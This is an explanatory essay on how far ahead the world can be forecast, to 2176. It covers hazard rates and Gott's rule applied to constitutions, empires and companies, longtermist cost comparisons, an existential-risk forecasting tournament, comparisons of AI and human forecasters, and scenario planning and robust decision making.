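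An average stays predictable only while the conditions that determine it stay the same or change predictably. Greenhouse gases alter how much heat the Earth retains, so a forecast of the climate in 2176 also needs a forecast of emissions, which adds political and economic uncertainty to the physical uncertainty. Rennert and colleagues' 90% range for net carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 runs from minus 7 billion tonnes a year, meaning that people would remove more than they emit, to 62 billion.

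Prices and incomes differ from the weather because their shocks can last. A warm week has no effect on the average temperature a century later, but if a price follows a random walk, a jump raises every later price. Averaging over many years therefore reduces uncertainty much less. Some prices do seem to stay within limits. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The prices of more than a hundred minerals changed by less than a factor of ten over a century.

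### From eclipses to transistors

The table ranks some quantities from most to least predictable. The factors are rough, and those for population, income and technology extend results from much shorter horizons.

| Quantity in 2176 | Typical error of a forecast made in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time of an eclipse | Minutes | Laws of motion |
| Warmest and coldest months in a city | Almost none | The Earth's tilt |
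| Population of a developed country | Factor of 1.6 | Keyfitz's rule |
| Population of a developing country | Factor of 2.5 | Keyfitz's rule |
| Price of coal | Factor of up to about 3 | Its range over the past 150 years |
| World income per person | Factor of 4 | Müller and colleagues' range for 100 years |
| Cost of a technology with σ = 0.1 | Factor of 12 to 29 | Error formula, without and with runs of shocks |
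| Cost of a transistor | Factor of 740 or more | The same formula with σ = 0.24 |
| Weather on a given day | No better than the average for the date | Chaos |

Over 150 years, the formulas' main weakness is their assumption that the underlying process does not change. If transistors kept getting cheaper at their past rate until 2176, their cost would fall by a factor of about 10³², which is physically absurd. The trend must end before then, but the formula can't show when. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include some past breaks in trend, but almost all their evidence covers 20 years or less, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years.

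A change in the process can also speed up progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of progress in a decade, but Müller and his co-authors' range doesn't account for this because their data end in 2017. Physical limits can make a calculated range too wide, as with transistors. Population and income have no limit as close, and their calculated ranges are more likely to be too narrow.

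## What does the age of a thing say about how long it will last?

Forecasters looking ahead to 2176 often have to judge whether something, such as a constitution, a state or a company, will still exist. Its age is usually easy to look up, but whether age helps the forecast depends on how the thing's hazard rate, its yearly chance of ending, changes with age.

### Constant, rising and falling hazards

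If the hazard is constant, knowing a thing's age doesn't help a forecaster predict how much longer it will last. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found this pattern in the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, and an emperor who had already ruled for twenty years still had an even chance of ruling for another ten. A constant hazard is surprising here because a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years.

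If the hazard falls with age, old things tend to outlast new ones. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) compares a book that has been in print for three years with one that has been in print for three hundred. Most people would expect the newer book to go out of print first. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named this pattern after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen whose regulars speculated about how long comedians' careers would last.

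Old things can be more likely to last than new ones even if nothing gets sturdier with age. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 books. Half have a 20% chance of going out of print each year and half have a 2% chance, so the average risk is 11%. After ten years, about 54 of the risky books and 409 of the safe ones remain. The average risk has fallen to about 4% because most of the risky books are gone, even though each remaining book's own risk is the same as before. The same arithmetic applies to a single book if nobody knows which kind it is, because each year in print is evidence that it is one of the safe ones.

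Ord shows that the effect can appear even when each thing's own risk of ending rises with age, as long as it rises more slowly than exponentially. Human mortality rises exponentially, which may be why human lifespans don't show the effect.

### Gott's rule

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life. If so, there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of it. If a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, it would last another 24 years, three times its age. If three quarters had passed, it would last another two years and eight months, a third of its age. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit, and Gott published his method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

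The general rule follows from the same assumption. Suppose a thing is a years old and will last T years in total. At a random moment, the fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least another t years if T is at least a + t, which means that the fraction is no more than a/(a + t). The probability of that is the same number:

chance of lasting another t years = a/(a + t)

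For a 95% range, Gott leaves out the first and last fortieths of a thing's life. If a thing is a years old and one fortieth of its life has passed, it will last another 39a years. If 39 fortieths have passed, it will last another a/39 years.

The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, or 237 years. Gott's rule gives it a 237/387 chance of lasting another 150 years, about 61%. The 95% range for its remaining life is 6 to about 9,200 years.

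Pierre-Simon Laplace had reached almost the same formula in the early nineteenth century by imagining an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and repeats, and the first n balls drawn are all white. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the next t are all white is (n + 1)/(n + t + 1). After 237 white balls, the chance that the next 150 are all white is also 61%. The share of black balls in the urn is fixed but unknown, and each white ball drawn is evidence that it is small.

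### Constitutions as a test case

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, collected the histories of 792 national constitutions that took effect between 1789 and 2006. They counted a constitution as ending when a country suspended it or replaced it without following its own amendment rules. They used survival analysis, which let them include the 192 constitutions still in force, even though their full lifespans aren't yet known. Half of the constitutions had ended by age 18, and 19% lasted to age 50.

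If the risk were constant, losing half in 18 years would put it at about 3.8% a year. The chance of lasting another 150 years would be 0.5^(150/18), or about 0.3%. Gott's rule gives 61%, about 200 times as much.

The estimates differ because they use different evidence. Gott's rule uses only the age of the American constitution. The constant-hazard estimate uses data on other constitutions and ignores the American one's age, treating it as if it were new and typical. That is hard to believe after 237 years, because a constitution with a 3.8% chance of ending each year has about one chance in 9,000 of lasting that long.

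The hazard also seems to fall. It averages about 3.0% a year between ages 18 and 50, and Elkins and colleagues conclude that it mostly declines with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), which quotes their later book, gives a yearly risk that peaks at 2.7% around age 15 and is 2% at age 50. These rates look too low. If the risk never exceeded 2.7%, about 59% of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years, but the book reports that only half last longer than that. Even at 2% a year, a constitution would have only a 5% chance of lasting another 150 years.

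A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence by assuming that some constitutions are more durable than others, as the publisher's books were. Suppose 2% of constitutions are durable, with a 0.5% risk of ending each year, and the rest have a 4% risk. A constitution that has lasted 237 years then has a 99% chance of being durable, up from 2% before its age was known, and about a 47% chance of lasting another 150 years. These proportions are invented, but they show how one constitution's long survival can outweigh the poor record of constitutions in general.

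A constitution's chances of lasting also depend on how easily it can be changed. Elkins and colleagues estimate that one that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. The US Constitution is hard to amend, but its courts can reinterpret it, which the researchers found also helps constitutions last. Even a very old constitution can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years. Gott's rule would have put the chance of its being replaced that year at about 0.6%.

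### The quarrel over Gott's rule

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks people should not use Gott's rule on anything whose typical lifespan they know. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets." Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died by 2008 without reaching twice their 1999 age.

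Gott replied that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list, not to one picked because it was old. Caves agrees, but argues that this leaves the rule with no predictive power. About half of all dogs alive on a given day are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28. A forecaster who knows the dog's age should take the usual spread of lifespans for dogs, remove those shorter than 14 years and base the forecast on the rest.

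The US Constitution is more like one of the old dogs than a dog picked at random. People ask how long it will last partly because it is so old, and they ask more often during political crises, when it may be more likely than usual to end.

Gott has tested the rule on groups chosen without regard to age. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a success rate of about 94.5% for the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared. But Ord shows that the rule is bound to do well in such tests, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. It would do well even for people, because its errors, with forecasts far too short for babies and far too long for the old, balance out across the group. The tests show that the rule is well calibrated, but a forecaster who knows typical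 lifespans can be equally well calibrated and much more accurate.

Caves accepts Gott's rule for things with no identifiable timescale, but he thinks most human institutions have one. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years, so Gott's rule implied an even chance that they would wait at least another 99. Caves thought this unreasonable, because players, managers and owners change much faster than that. The Cubs won in 2016. Gott's rule implied about an 8% chance of a win in the nine seasons from 2008 to 2016, compared with 26% if all 30 clubs were equally good.

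The answer also depends on when a forecaster thinks the thing began. A historian might say that the Civil War ended the original American system and that the present one dates from 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment guaranteed equal protection of the laws. That system would have a 51% chance of lasting another 150 years. The exact text in force in 2026 dates from the last amendment, in 1992, and would have an 18% chance. A forecaster can settle which date to use by making the question precise. If the question is whether the document of 1789 will still be in force, with whatever amendments, the right age is 237 years.

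Ord defends the rule more modestly, as a good starting estimate when age is almost all anyone knows. Forecasters know more than that about the Constitution. Constitutions seldom last 50 years, so 61% is probably too high.

### States, empires and companies

States last much longer than constitutions, but researchers disagree about whether they become more likely to collapse as they get older. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant risk of collapse at every age. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), Ciliberti found the same pattern in 168 empires from the past five thousand years, with an average lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. A new empire would have about a 51% chance of lasting 150 years on Arbesman's average and 60% on Ciliberti's.

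Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Their survival analysis covered 324 states and found similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A second database of 291 societies gave much the same result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage and increasing complexity could weaken states over time.

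Mixing sturdy and fragile states makes the average risk fall with age, as it did for the publisher's books, so the rise means that many individual states were becoming more fragile. The main doubt is that historians may have lost track of many states that lasted only a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were.

The disagreement may come partly from the size and choice of the samples. Ciliberti found no significant departure from a constant hazard, but he notes that this does not prove the hazard is constant, and a test on 168 empires could miss a moderate rise. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an ending. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium count as one empire, but each Chinese dynasty counts separately. For Scheffer and colleagues, an ending can be anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population.

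The choice of method matters less for the United States, which turned 250 in 2026, than it did for its constitution. Gott's rule gives the country about a 63% chance of lasting another 150 years, and Ciliberti's constant hazard gives 60%. The estimates are similar because the country's age is close to the average lifespan of an empire, whereas the Constitution is 13 times as old as the median constitution. Neither figure accounts for how different a modern democracy is from an ancient empire.

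Companies have much shorter lives. *The mortality of companies*, a 2015 paper by Madeleine Daepp and three colleagues, covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within a decade or so, whatever their age or industry. Many merged with another company or were bought by one, so their factories and staff often carried on under a new name.

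If half of the surviving companies disappeared each decade, only about one in 33,000 would last 150 years. Some have lasted far longer, such as the Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi, which by tradition was founded in 578 and stayed independent until 2006. A constant hazard can therefore describe large listed companies over a few decades without holding for every business over centuries.

| Kind of thing | Cases | Typical lifespan | Risk as it ages |
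|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Over 25,000 | Median about 10 years | Constant |
| Constitutions | 792 | Median 18 years | Mostly falls |
| Empires (Arbesman) | 41 | Mean about 220 years | Constant |
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 168 | Mean 298 years | Constant |
| Premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | 324 | About 200 years | Rises for 200 years, then level |

### How long do the effects of an action last?

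Hazard rates also apply to efforts to benefit the future. Longtermists believe that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. A common objection is that nobody can predict such effects. The philosopher Christian Tarsney quantifies this objection in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023).

He considers actions meant to make a lasting difference, such as helping humanity survive a danger. In any later year, something may cancel that difference, such as a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the yearly chance of cancellation is r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is (1 − r)^t.

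Suppose the action brings the same benefit every year until something cancels it, and the chance of that happening is r each year. The share of the total expected benefit that arrives in the first 150 years is 1 − (1 − r)^150, the same formula as for cumulative risk. If r is 1%, 78% of the benefit arrives by 2176. If r is 0.1%, only 14% does, and the distant future matters much more. A reform with the same annual risk of ending as a typical constitution, 3.8%, would deliver 99.7% of its expected benefit by 2176.

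Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements for poor children would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The same money could instead pay ten people to work for a year on preventing human extinction. Their 20,000 hours are two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. He assumes, in effect, that all of that work could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, so the donation would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

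If the world's population stayed at ten billion, that increase would be worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰, or 0.0002 healthy years for each year that humanity survived. Humanity would have to last 50 million years on average to match the supplements, so r would have to be below one in 50 million.

Tarsney gets a very different answer when he assumes that people eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The population then grows roughly with the cube of time, and preventing extinction is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135, or one in 7,400 a year. That limit is still hard to meet. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity only an even chance of surviving the next century, which implies a risk of about 0.7% a year, some fifty times the limit.

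But nobody knows r, and small values of r contribute far more to the expected benefit than large ones. When the benefit grows with the cube of time, its expected total is proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the total 10,000 times larger. If someone is 99% sure that r is 1% but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.1%, the unlikely case contributes about a hundred times as much to the expected benefit as the likely one.

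The main objection is that the case for longtermism may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Tarsney accepts that it does on some plausible views. He thinks the case is strong for anyone willing simply to maximise expected value, but many people would refuse to let a one-in-a-trillion chance outweigh hundreds of lives they could almost certainly save. Longtermists can answer that the donation's chance of success is tiny partly because the donation is tiny. Under Tarsney's assumption, there would be a gain of one percentage point if everyone worked on the problem, and few people would ignore that. But the case would still depend on people settling space, which may never happen.

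Some estimates Tarsney cites are far more favourable. One implies that $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million, which is five million times the reduction he assumes. With ten billion people, that would be worth 1,000 healthy years for each year the benefit lasted, and would match the supplements within ten years. A donor who believed that estimate would have reason to fund extinction prevention even if they didn't care about the distant future.

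## Can expert panels, forecasting tournaments or AI systems see that far?

Tarsney's comparison depends on the chance of human extinction, which cannot be estimated from past cases. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect careful estimates of such dangers. About half of its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field, and the rest were superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts had proved unusually accurate. Its 172 questions covered nuclear war, pandemics, AI, climate change and related subjects, with horizons from about two years to the end of the century.

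From June to October, participants forecast alone, then in groups of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed groups where each side tried to persuade the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

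These figures depend on who took part and how the organisers asked. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a leading concern. Just over half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

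### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

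Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

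A median cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that nearly everyone shares. The participants shared several about technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
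| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The percentages are the chances each group gave to the results AI later achieved. In every row, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. That made the experts less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so neither group was better overall at judging how fast technology moves.

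### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The institute hoped that near-term results would help show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Giving more weight to the most accurate participants therefore would not settle whether the risk of extinction is nearer 1% or 6%. Short-range skill may still help at long range, but testing that requires outcomes for the long-range questions too. Luck also has a large effect on a ranking based on 38 questions, several of them about closely related technologies, and would hide a modest correlation. The participants could also all be wrong about 2100 in the same direction, as most were about the Olympiad.

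The Olympiad result is a reason to trust the experts more on how quickly AI improves at mathematics, but not necessarily on the risk of extinction. The experts had given the result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the other group's 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally, and treated each as a single forecaster, would therefore raise their trust in the experts' view of AI progress in mathematics from 50% to 79%. But a person can expect very rapid progress and still think extinction unlikely, for example because they expect people to keep control of AI.

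Discussion did not resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely moved either side. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would make the same forecasts. The format may also have hindered persuasion. One participant recalled that he often waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they arrived.

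### Paying for answers nobody will live to see

Tournaments rely on rewarding accuracy, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that this one offered accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030. A prize paid in 150 years would be worth almost nothing today, since at 3% interest even a guaranteed $1 would be worth only about 1.2 cents. If research raised a trader's estimate of an event's probability from 50% to 90%, a contract paying $1 in 2176 if the event happened would be worth less than half a cent more to the trader.

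Discounting also makes the contract's price hard to interpret. A price of 1.2 cents could mean that traders are certain of the event and want 3% annual interest, or that they give it a 1.2% chance and want no interest. A market could solve this by investing the stakes, which at 3% would grow about 84-fold in 150 years. But the forecaster still wouldn't live to be paid, and the institution holding the money would have to survive until then. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 150 years would be only 22%.

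Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, several teams answer the same question without seeing one another's work, and each scores higher the closer its answer is to the others'. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same.

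The method has done well on questions with known answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the events themselves. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But when the answer is only a few months away, forecasters have similar evidence to work from. Over 150 years, the easiest way to match other teams may be to repeat the conventional view.

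Reciprocal scoring also penalizes forecasters who correctly see something that others miss. In 2022 a forecaster who thought AI had a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and knew that superforecasters would say about 2%, would have scored better by saying 2%. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. But people with unusual opinions may be worse at guessing what everyone else thinks, so this doesn't show that the risks are low. Those most worried about AI did overestimate how worried the others were.

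Another remedy is to ask near-term questions whose answers bear on distant ones. For example, the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will favor the experts' view by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91), which is hardly any evidence.

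The participants most and least worried about AI made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators, so the outcomes will provide little evidence of which side is right about extinction. Even when the sides disagree, someone has to judge how strongly an event in 2030 bears on 2100 or 2176, and there are no past cases to check that judgement against. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves say the gains may be confined to the next one to five years, though they think even that could save many lives.

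Long-dated public bets put forecasters' reputations at stake as well as their money. On Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation, people publish their predictions and reasons, and the winnings go to charity. Even a carefully worded bet can be hard to settle. Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Covid-19 killed more people than that, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which remains disputed.

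Bets on extinction also have the problem that nobody would be left to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this by paying the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not destroyed the world by 2030. The bet works like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. In a 150-year version, the borrower's descendants would have to repay a loan they never agreed to.

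### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply and without prizes. Their accuracy on short-range questions has risen quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

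This came sooner than most people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, recounts a 2025 debate in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert expected it to do so by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

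Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in a reply titled *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their answers. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market prices they see. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

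*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, gives some support to both complaints. The human score on market questions rests on 57 resolved questions. Of 527 entries on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecast close to the market price isn't necessarily copied from it, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. But the benchmark's simpler AI models scored only 51.5 without the price, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, while repeating it would have scored about 71.

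Tournaments on Metaculus are a fairer comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave ten of its best forecasters three days for each of 99 questions. They could discuss their answers, which Metaculus hid from the AI systems. The human team beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, a gap that could be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in the summer tournament.

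The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the human team led by 20 points, meaning it gave the actual outcomes about 22% more probability on average. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. Four of the ten people still beat every individual AI system in the summer of 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest on 20 August that summer. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best people. The live contests make rough parity between people and AI on short-range questions very plausible, whatever the faults of ForecastBench.

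AI may soon forecast better than people, though how much better is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes a rough estimate based partly on how far computers have surpassed people at chess. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, an AI near the limit of possible forecasting skill might on average have given it 54% to 62%. Even that AI would remain unsure about most close questions a few months ahead.

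### From months to centuries

All the questions in the spring tournament, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, had answers by the end of May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench also lean towards the shortest horizons. A system can do well on such questions by finding the latest news and slightly adjusting a recent figure, but there is no recent figure to adjust for a technology that does not exist yet.

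Favouring the status quo can help with forecasts a few months ahead but could harm forecasts 150 years ahead. Metaculus tells its AI systems that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", and two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament ended in "no". *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that expecting slow change may be a good rule for short-range questions but a bad one for long-range questions. Forecasters also get too few long-range results to learn when to drop that rule.

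Short tournaments also barely test the small probabilities that matter most over long periods. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance of happening in the next three months and another gives it 1%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are practically the same. Over the 600 such periods in 150 years, however, a constant risk of 0.1% would imply a 45% chance that the event happens by 2176, while a constant risk of 1% would imply a 99.8% chance. A tournament would need about 300 similar questions with no such event before 1% began to look too high.

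AI progress, which could change the pace of everything else, has been especially hard to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by the end of the year. In November, mathematicians and AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

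Alexander also describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations over thousands of simulated years. Unlike with real history, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see how often each outcome follows. The same method could score forecasts over simulated centuries. But the game's designers have already listed every technology players can discover, which removes one of the main reasons real long-range forecasts fail.

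Researchers could run a test closer to real history by training an AI only on texts printed before 1876 and asking it about the following 150 years. Unlike a living historian, the AI would have no information about those years from its training. It would have far less text to learn from than a modern system, and researchers would need to keep hindsight out of the questions, since asking about nuclear weapons, for example, would reveal that someone had invented them.

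## How can one plan for 150 years without a reliable forecast?

Some decisions that will affect people in 2176 have to be made without a reliable forecast. A city that builds a flood barrier, or a country that buries nuclear waste, commits its descendants without knowing what world they will live in. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND report by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, suggests that planners can ask which actions taken now would serve people's long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the future will bring. The methods for answering that question differ mainly in how much they rely on later generations to keep monitoring and adjusting the plan.

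### Scenario planning

Scenario planning is the oldest of these methods and needs no mathematics. A typical exercise goes like this:

1. Name the decision and the period it has to cover.
2. List the forces that could affect the result, and separate those already under way from those that could go either way.
3. Pick the two or three uncertain forces that matter most and combine their possible outcomes into three or four futures.
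4. Write a story of how the world reaches each future, and check that the parts fit together.
5. Ask how the decision would turn out in each future, and change it where it does badly.
6. Choose early signs that would show which future is arriving.

A water company planning a reservoir might write a story for each combination of wetter or drier weather and a growing or shrinking population. The stories matter because managers who have imagined how a drought could empty the reservoir are more likely to take the danger seriously than those who have only seen a number.

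The standard success story comes from the oil company Shell. In 1972 a team led by the planner Pierre Wack told managers that the era of cheap oil was likely to end. Demand was growing fast, and some Gulf states already earned more from oil than they could spend, so those states had little reason to raise output. About a year later Arab producers cut supplies, and the price quadrupled. Wack later wrote that Shell adjusted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought through such a shock.

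This is weak evidence that the method works. Wack was describing his own work, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without it. Shell also bought half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973 and lost heavily when customers cancelled their orders. And the price shock came within about a year, so the case is little help in judging whether the method works over a century.

Experiments with scenario exercises have had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who did a scenario exercise made better decisions and were less swayed by the wording of a choice. But a classroom case can't show whether organisations do better over decades. Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises could make experts worse at forecasting. After they imagined many possible futures for a country, the probabilities they gave to those futures added up to well over 100%.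 The experts who were most open to different views made this mistake most.

A detailed story also seems more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although two events happening together can't be more likely than one of them happening. Scenarios are therefore better for finding weaknesses in a plan than for estimating probabilities.

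### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes turned the testing step into a systematic search called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for common features among the futures in which it fails, revise the policy to address that weakness and test it again. They stop when the remaining failures are rare, mild or too expensive to prevent.

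Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would. Suppose a coastal city can wait and repair flood damage as it happens, or build a large barrier now. It can also follow a staged plan, in which it raises its walls a little, buys land for a barrier and builds it only after a serious flood. The table gives invented costs over 150 years in billions of pounds, including flood damage, with regret in brackets.

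| Future | Wait | Barrier now | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sea-level rise, shrinking city | 2 (0) | 20 (18) | 5 (3) |
| Slow sea-level rise, growing city | 6 (0) | 20 (14) | 7 (1) |
| Fast sea-level rise, shrinking city | 25 (4) | 21 (0) | 22 (1) |
| Fast sea-level rise, growing city | 90 (68) | 22 (0) | 30 (8) |
| Largest regret | 68 | 18 | 8 |

In each of the four futures, the staged plan costs more than the best policy, but never by more than £8 billion. It does worst when the sea rises fast and the city grows, because the city waits for a serious flood before it starts building. The planners could revise it so that building starts once the sea has risen by a set amount. Suppose the extra measuring and design work adds £1 billion in each future where the sea rises slowly, and the earlier start saves £5 billion in the worst future. The costs become £6 billion, £8 billion, £22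 billion and £25 billion, and the largest regret falls to £4 billion.

*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives a similar example from climate policy. A government requires emissions cuts, with a "safety valve" that eases the requirement if the cuts become too expensive. The government doesn't have to predict the cost, because the policy adjusts to it.

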